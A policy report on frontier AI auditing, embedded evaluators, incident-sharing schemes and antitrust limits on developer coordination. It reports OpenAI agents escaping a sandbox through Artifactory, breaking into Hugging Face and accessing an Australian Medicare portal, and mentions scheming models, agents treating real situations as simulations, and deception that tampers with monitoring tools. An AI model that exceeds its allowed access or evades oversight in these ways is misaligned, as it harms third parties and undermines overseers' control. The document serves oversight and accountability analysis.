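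*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit of a frontier developer should involve. It proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they would benefit if their advice were adopted.

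### An audit from start to finish

The auditor and the developer first agree on the audit's scope, which can range from one product to the whole company. A narrow audit of the thirty-day promise might cover the public chatbot but miss jailbreaks that went unfixed for months in the version for business customers. It might also examine filter settings that the company has since changed. Brundage and colleagues add that protecting a product well does little good if the company guards its model weights badly.

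The framework was written for closed models, and only part of it suits open-weight developers. Anyone can test published weights, so the auditor of an open-weight developer should concentrate on the decision to release. The auditor should check whether the company tested an altered version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and whether it did so before announcing a release date.

An audit also depends on what the auditor may see. Access to the model, preferably with its filters removed, lets the auditor see what the filters block. Logs show when a fix reached users. Staff may remember a jailbreak report that nobody logged, and training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the auditor's own tests. If the company selects all of this material, the auditor will probably see the company's best work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assume the worst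 when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

Auditors also have secrets to protect. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to Google DeepMind staff.

Once access is settled, the auditor has to decide how much evidence to collect. Suppose the company received 400 jailbreak reports and fixed 20 of them late. An auditor who checks 30 at random has about a 20% chance of finding no late fixes. Checking 60 cuts that to about 4%. If the company picks the sample, it can leave out all the late fixes.

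Dates added to records after the fact are weak evidence. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. An industry body should therefore tell its members, long before the first audit, which records to keep.

Auditors can also have more evidence than they can review. After the Hugging Face break-in, two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI's agents. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

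The auditor then has to state a finding specific enough to act on, such as "Seven of 60 fixes were late, and two took four months" rather than "The process is broadly effective." METR was blunt in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

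The company gets a right of reply before the auditor publishes the report. If the company shows that the auditor misread a date, for example, the auditor should correct the error. But the company could also use the reply to negotiate over wording or delay the report until interest fades. A fixed reply period, perhaps two weeks, would limit the delay. The auditor can print the company's remaining objections beside the findings rather than soften the findings.

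The parties should settle who controls publication before the audit starts, because a company has a strong reason to restrict it after seeing a bad finding. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a contract that let a developer keep confidential information out of an evaluator's report. Such information may include the evidence that a model is dangerous. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each participating company a private report and let it approve which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

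One solution is to give the board and the regulator the full report and publish a redacted version in which the auditor explains how the redactions affect the conclusions. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep findings from regulators.

Finally, audits have to be repeated. Otherwise the auditor cannot know whether the company fixed anything, and the report becomes less accurate as the models change. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring the live system automatically. They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, so that readers know when it no longer applies.

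### Levels of assurance

Two auditors may both write "we found no evidence of a problem" even if one spent three weeks with a model and the other spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence such a finding deserves. They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
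|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; staff interviews, samples of logs, models without safeguards | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions as they happen | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring tools, or collusion | Possibly several million dollars a year |
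| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly several million dollars a year |

To check the thirty-day promise, a level 1 auditor would mostly read the company's own list of fixes. A level 2 auditor would compare a sample of the list with the actual changes to the software. Neither could rule out that the company kept a second, hidden list.

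Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report among the first level 1 audits. That report covered the risk that models might sabotage the company's work. In January the group thought that level 2 would be ready by mid-2026 and that levels 3 and 4 needed technology that did not exist yet.

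The assumption that a company cannot easily deceive its auditor applies only at level 3 and above. This matters for anyone who relies on today's audits, because the public most needs an audit when the company has something to hide. The Joint Commitment requires an external auditor but specifies no level, so a company could meet the December deadline by commissioning a short review.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

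On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask its developers why they made a decision, which an outsider with only the finished model can't do.

The companies and the evaluators then argued about the terms. Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic disputed that that account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. On 14 October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

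Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hides.

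Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects may not see the team's work, and that Anthropic will sometimes share details of a model's design after internal approval.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

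Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get much larger teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right that six people can't read everything. Bank examiners also have the backing of a regulator, which seems a more serious difference than team size.

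OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows how all five arrangements differ.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no customer data, privileged material or model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; talks mainly to pre-approved staff |
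| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inside of models to monitor and correct training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

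These are useful projects, but they give outsiders much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that none of the four teams can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

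The assessors have been fairly open about the limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions publicly as an essential part of the deal. Under the conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. METR said in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

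Employees may also hesitate to talk to auditors. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it said were violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the firings might lead careful employees to avoid assessors. A standard could protect staff who answer an auditor's questions honestly, and it could let the auditor interview them without a manager present.

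Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most important gap for an industry body. The projects examine models and some of the tests and monitors that OpenAI uses to control them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI nevertheless says the work supports its promise of independent assessment under the White House accord. A company can therefore consider that promise kept before anyone has audited its compliance.

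### Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all these evaluators. Even an honest evaluator has reason to soften its criticism of a company that can decline to invite it back. Reuters reports that the companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

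Refusing payment only partly protects an auditor's independence. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models. If a developer withdrew that access, METR could no longer assess its models.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire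 declined.

Licensing could keep out auditors who are incompetent or too close to their clients, if the licensor is also independent. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require developers to hire them. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.) Elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the private regulators would work out how to keep developers within that limit. But developers would choose which licensed firm to hire, so lenient firms could win more business, as with the certifiers in the early version of SB 813.

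California's AB 1405 takes the lighter approach of a public register. Under the bill's 2025 text, which may differ from the final version, AI auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which publishes their details and takes reports of misconduct. The register lets clients identify an auditor, but enrolment does not prove that the auditor can evaluate a frontier model. A register also matters most where a law requires audits. SB 53 does not, though Illinois will require them of large developers from 2028.

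SAFA reportedly plans to accredit individual auditors and audit organisations. The founders have published no criteria, fees or procedure for removing an auditor. They know what a competent evaluator must be able to do and could write a good technical exam. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also decide who passes, an evaluator that embarrasses one of them may worry about its accreditation with all three. Brundage and colleagues would instead create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, with the government approving its standards. SAFA could move partway towards this model by letting a panel with no current or recent employees of SAFA's members decide on accreditation.

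### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Because the plant chose and paid the auditor, an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

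Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old rules and randomly selected the rest for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
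- Independent engineers returned to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

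The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. The drop was modest, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them, so the difference came largely from the incentives and not from a few dishonest people. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so their separate effects are unknown. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment statewide.

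### What carries over to frontier AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it works with any number of auditors. If the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment each paid $1.2 million into a fund, the money would cover six audits at the lower end of the level 2 estimate and leave $1.2 million for checking the auditors. These companies could easily afford that. But they should not run the fund, because together they would have the same power over the auditors' income that each company has now.

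Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. If five organisations can audit a frontier developer, but two sell it other services and a third has no staff free, the draw is between two names the developer could have guessed. Rotation might provide some of the same benefit. An auditor who knows that a competitor will take over in two years and read the same files has a reason not to leave anything out. But each new team needs months to learn how the company works.

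Having few potential clients also makes the original problem worse, because an evaluator depends more on each one. An evaluator that loses one of six frontier developers loses a sixth of the market, and perhaps its only chance to study the most capable model, whereas a Gujarat auditor who lost one plant could look for another among hundreds.

Back-checks can also be used for some findings in AI audits. An engineer can measure the same chimney twice and expect roughly the same number, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety team has enough authority. A second team should therefore recheck facts, such as dates, test scores and whether a document existed when the company says it did. If an audit report contains 40 such findings and five are false, a second team that rechecks eight at random has about a 69% chance of catching at least one false one. This would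 cost far less than a second audit, as long as the developer has to give the second team the same access.

Unlike voluntary AI audit reports, the reports in the Gujarat experiment also went to a regulator that could punish plants, including by closing them. More accurate reports alone probably would not have led the plants to spend money on cleaner equipment.

### Whether an audit changes anything

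Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, once led responsible AI strategy at Meta. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also describes a September paper she co-wrote for CDT, which warns that companies could capture the audit system or use it to keep out competitors, and that audits aimed at catastrophes may overlook harms to civil rights.

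Supporters of audits had already argued that developers would respond to audit findings without being ordered to. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American government institutes found before models were released, and that the developers then fixed. This is evidence that testing can lead to fixes. But a developer will willingly fix a faulty filter because the fix takes little effort and nobody wants the fault. It is much less clear that a developer would postpone a launch for three months because an auditor thought its monitoring was weak.

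Another answer relies on customers and insurers. An August 2026 article in Fortune argues that independent verification could become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, and give insurers a basis for pricing catastrophic risk. A developer with a bad report would then pay more for insurance or lose contracts. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* goes further and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. This gives insurers a better incentive than auditors have to assess risk accurately. However, some insurers already exclude harms from AI, and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes, so insurers would have little financial reason to consider how severe those could be.

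These answers mostly support Bogen's narrower claim. They depend on a customer, an insurer or a regulator to make a bad finding expensive for the company, which an auditor can't do alone. Her critics could still be right that the government doesn't always have to fill this role. An industry body could start by adding a modest duty to fix problems to its audit contracts. For each serious finding, the company would have to name a remedy and a date, the auditor would return on that date, and the body would publish the result whether or not the company had done the work.

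## Sharing incident reports and coordinating among competitors

An auditor who returns on a fixed date may learn of an accident months after it happened, and other developers whose models have the same weakness may never hear of it. Prompt incident reports can alert both. But companies that study their accidents together also learn about one another's products, and competition law limits what they may agree to do about the accidents.

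### What an incident-sharing scheme needs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings, and incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority about a particular event. Incident response is containing the damage, which takes staff that a reporting requirement does not provide.

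*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It lists design choices, including who reports, who receives the report, whether near misses count and what happens afterwards.

The definition of an incident probably matters most. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. A scheme that received 20,000 reports and spent one hour on each would need about 11 people working full-time for a year just to read them. The Forum therefore wants narrow triggers for formal reports and a voluntary channel for near misses.

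The Forum also warns against deadlines so short that companies have to report before they understand the cause. That is a good reason to report in stages, but not to delay the first warning. Hugging Face's first notice about the July attack described only limited access to datasets and credentials. The company added a detailed timeline on 27 July and corrected its account of third parties' involvement on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

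After an incident, the victim needs to know which passwords to change, a rival needs enough technical detail to look for the same flaw, and a regulator may want to know who was at fault. A company will tell victims and rivals much more readily if the regulator cannot use the report against it.

US aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Removing names would protect an AI developer much less, because only a few companies could have had an accident during a very large training run.

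Finally, somebody has to turn the reports into better rules. If three companies report that agents escaped through software used to download code, a standards body should add that route to its tests and set a deadline for members to close it.

### The Forum's agreement and SAFE

The Frontier Model Forum's members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of a different scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. The table compares the two schemes, using the Forum's own descriptions for the first and reports from Axios (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026) and Cybersecurity Dive for SAFE.

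| | Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| What members share | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with no triggering event | Unauthorised access to outside systems, leaks of confidential data, continued probing after the operator suspects that it is unauthorised, and some near misses |
| Deadline | None in the published descriptions | 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to tell SAFE, 30 days for a preliminary public report, 90 days for an update on repairs |
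| Recipient | Other members | SAFE and the affected organisations, with governments as observers |
| Confidentiality | Members may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety or security | Confidential first report, then publication where appropriate |
| Protection for the reporter | Limits on use by other members | No formal safe harbour |
| Route to a standard | Guidance and test datasets | Recommended controls, reusable tests and detection rules |

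In February, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share or what they hold back. SAFE would be much stricter than the Forum's scheme, but it was still a request for comments in early September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

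Two parts of the SAFE draft are worth copying. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had, which Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares to an aircraft's flight recorder. They would also have to report an incident even if the agent treated its situation as a simulation. Without that clause, a developer could classify an escape during a test as a testing error and not disclose it.

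The lack of legal protection could be a serious weakness. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had some of the most serious incidents, do not belong to the alliance. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both organisations, Amazon having joined the alliance on the day the draft came out, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The two companies could press for a common report format, so that no company has to describe the same incident twice.

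Neither scheme includes both companies involved in the July attack. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, belongs to the Forum, while Hugging Face helped draft SAFE. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members but will start with other frontier developers. A scheme should require members to warn any victim, including non-members.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes the dates of the attack from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The agents escaped mainly through Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply them with code packages without giving them direct internet access. The table combines Willison's timeline with the two companies' statements.

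| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet indirectly | The timeline shows no response from OpenAI |
| 4 July | Agents, having taken control of Artifactory in June, overload it and cause an outage | OpenAI finds the flaw, fixes it and tells the software's vendor |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the attack without knowing who is behind it |
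| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | It tells the public and says it has told law enforcement; OpenAI contacts it about the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates a new break-in to its own systems | OpenAI starts revoking stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learns that it already has | Both companies realise that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
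| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public learns whose agents they were |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services | The public learns of more victims; OpenAI says it will keep notifying service owners |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the break-in, and told the public a day later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the break-in, which makes OpenAI look slow to disclose, but the delay came mostly from how long OpenAI took to notice what its agents were doing.

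A 15-day deadline like California's would therefore have changed very little. Its effect depends on when the clock starts:

| Start of the clock | Report due | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in on 11 July | 26 July | None; OpenAI had already told Hugging Face and the public |
| OpenAI's discovery on 20 July | 4 August | None; OpenAI could have waited two weeks longer |
| The Artifactory outage on 4 July | 19 July | An earlier warning about the agents, but eight days after the attack began |

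Even a 72-hour deadline running from 20 July would not have made OpenAI disclose the attack sooner. SAFE's deadline of four business days would have made more difference if it had run from 4 July and the outage had counted as a reportable near miss. Because 4 July was a Saturday, the report would have been due on Thursday 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face.

The report might still have prevented nothing, because nobody knew yet that Hugging Face would be the target, and SAFE's staff would have had only two days to read the report, see its importance and persuade OpenAI to stop the agents. More likely, having to write down how the agents took over Artifactory would have led OpenAI's own staff to ask what else the agents could reach.

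A reporting deadline also has no effect if the event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that nothing on its timeline qualified, whereas SAFE's definition plainly covers a break-in to another company's servers.

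Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis on 26 August, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the warning signs in May and June and the week when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. An industry body that commissions such a review should have it cover the whole period from the earliest warning sign until the last victim has been told. OpenAI's plan for improvements does include a more centralised incident response process.

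### The Medicare statistics portal

Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, but the public did not find out until September.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| June | The agent gains unauthorised access to the portal | Neither Fladgate nor Piper Alderman says when OpenAI or the government noticed |
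| 28 July | OpenAI says it has found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI does not mention the portal |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the access | The public learns of it |
| 10 November | The government releases its review's recommendations | The government calls OpenAI's disclosure inadequate |

If a 15-day reporting period had started with the access itself, the report would have been due by 15 July at the latest, 70 days before Albanese spoke. The government could have checked its systems much earlier, and Hugging Face's investigators might have learned that their case wasn't isolated.

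The effect of starting the reporting clock when OpenAI found out can't be calculated without knowing that date. In July, OpenAI was still reviewing its models' activity and finding more accounts the models had used (OpenAI, 2026). It may not yet have known about the portal, or it may have known and considered the access less serious. A scheme should therefore record when the event happened, when the developer first had evidence of it, and when it understood what had happened. The scheme should also require developers to search their logs, because otherwise companies that look less carefully will have less to report.

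Who receives a report also matters, because a confidential report to an American exchange or to California's emergency office would not necessarily have reached Canberra. SAFE's draft requirement to notify affected organisations as soon as possible would have been more useful than any of its later deadlines.

Australia's review recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended exploring limits on how officials may use what companies disclose. According to Piper Alderman, a parliamentary committee had proposed similar limits in October for information that developers volunteer, but the government's announcement of its new rules did not mention them. The government should probably protect prompt and complete reports but not the underlying conduct. It could then penalise a developer for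 ignoring an escape recorded in its own logs, without punishing it for handing over the logs.

### Why rivals may share a test but not a release date

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as automatically illegal, and the Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

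Suppose three developers adopt the same test for hacking ability, and each promises not to release a model that fails. One passes and releases its model in March, while another needs until June to fix its safeguards. They still compete, and the company with better safety engineers reaches customers first. If all three instead agree to wait until June, the best-prepared company gains nothing from being ready early, and customers lose three months of competition.

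A court could also treat a test as an agreement on release dates if the three companies choose one that takes ninety days when thirty would do, or one that they know nobody can pass this year. The companies could also design a test to hurt a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed liability against a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. A body that writes tests for open-weight developers without giving them a vote may run a similar risk.

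Incident reports carry a smaller risk of the same kind. For example, competitors could learn when to expect a launch from a report that an agent escaped while its developer was training a model for release in November. The scheme's staff should remove such details before passing the report on, and only security and safety teams should receive it. The Forum's list of permitted uses serves a similar purpose. The US competition agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but their statement did not cover companies' plans for future models.

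### Protection for standards work and advance opinions

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within ninety days of starting the work, anyone who successfully sues it over that work can recover only their actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss.

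The 2004 Act would give a body like SAFA only limited help. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. Three founders voting among themselves would not meet these requirements. The Act covers voluntary standards but excludes agreements on prices or on dividing markets. It protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. Those companies could get similar protection for joint research and testing under an older part of the same statute, again by notifying the agencies.

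Companies can also consult the antitrust agencies before they act. The Justice Department issues business review letters that state whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. In 2014 the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which businesses would share cyber threat information. An AI industry body could submit its incident-sharing scheme for review in the same way. The process can take months, though, and the department can change its mind. A favourable letter also does not stop customers, competitors or state attorneys general from suing.

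Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers, if the restriction is necessary and leaves enough competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, standards normally raise no problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. A body that makes its tests compulsory for members loses part of that safe harbour and would have to justify the obligation. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but it doesn't have to.

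In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on cleaning car exhaust gases. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid and had assured one another that they would not clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their standardising the tank's filler neck. AI developers may likewise agree on how to measure a safeguard, but they should not promise one another to improve it no further than the law requires.

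### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Fladgate reports that he also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the call to slow down.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging". He worried that a few leading companies would use coordination to protect their position. Aidan Gomez had similarly accused them of forming a cartel. This concern is reasonable for a broad waiver, but weaker for one that covers only named tests and incident reports and requires the companies to admit competitors.

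OpenAI argues that safety work needs no antitrust waiver. It is probably right about publishing tests, sharing attacks and accrediting auditors, which rivals in other industries have long done in some form. A waiver for that work would mainly spare the companies the cost of lawsuits they would usually win. But the argument does not cover an agreement on how fast to develop AI, the part of Amodei's essay that most needs legal protection.

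The Justice Department has reportedly taken an interest too. Neither it nor the FTC could grant a complete antitrust waiver, because each can only promise not to sue, and private plaintiffs could still claim triple damages unless Congress changed the law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not give the oil companies immunity. AI companies therefore have reason to be careful when they meet the White House task force, even though the FTC's chairman helps to lead it.

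Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in September to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support efforts to "pace the frontier". The companies would still need the Commission's competition officials to approve the terms, because an invitation would not exempt them from Article 101.

### How risky each joint act is

The grades below are rough estimates for an agreement without special statutory protection. The facts of a particular case could raise or lower its grade.

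| Joint act | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test that anyone may use | Very low | Each company decides alone what to do with the result |
| Asking Congress together to impose a slowdown | Very low | US law protects genuine lobbying, even by rivals |
| Sharing jailbreaks and incident reports for security use | Low | The benefits are clear, if reports leave out launch plans |
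| Testing one another's released models | Low to moderate | Product teams might misuse the results |
| Testing one another's unreleased models | Moderate | Rivals learn about capabilities and timing |
| Requiring members to pass a test before release | Moderate | The test may delay products more than safety requires |
| Refusing to host or supply developers that do not join | High | Courts may treat it as a boycott of competitors |
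| Agreeing to stop at a capability limit until safeguards improve | High | The companies restrict their own development |
| Agreeing release dates or a general slowdown | Very high | The companies limit output directly |

OpenAI and Anthropic are already negotiating a contract to test each other's commercially available models and not keep each other's data, according to Fladgate. Musk has proposed that rivals test each other's models before release, which would find problems earlier but also show each company what its competitors were about to sell. An outside evaluator could run the same tests and tell competitors only what they need to fix their own models.

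Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit on development is harder to classify. Developers could argue that it resembles a safety test, because anyone who reaches the milestone may continue. But if the milestone is vague and the companies decide together who has reached it, the agreement works much like a joint pause. Defining the milestone in advance and having an independent body judge who has reached it would reduce the legal risk, but probably not enough to satisfy a cautious lawyer.

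Good intentions are a weak antitrust defence for AI companies that agree to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Justice Department sued American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. A court might treat an AI slowdown differently because it would aim to hold back a dangerous product rather than a safer one, but no company can safely count on that.

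A developer may still slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer can also publish the conditions under which it will pause, if it would follow them whatever its rivals did. A public offer to pause if competitors do the same is riskier, because the FTC can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even if nobody accepts.

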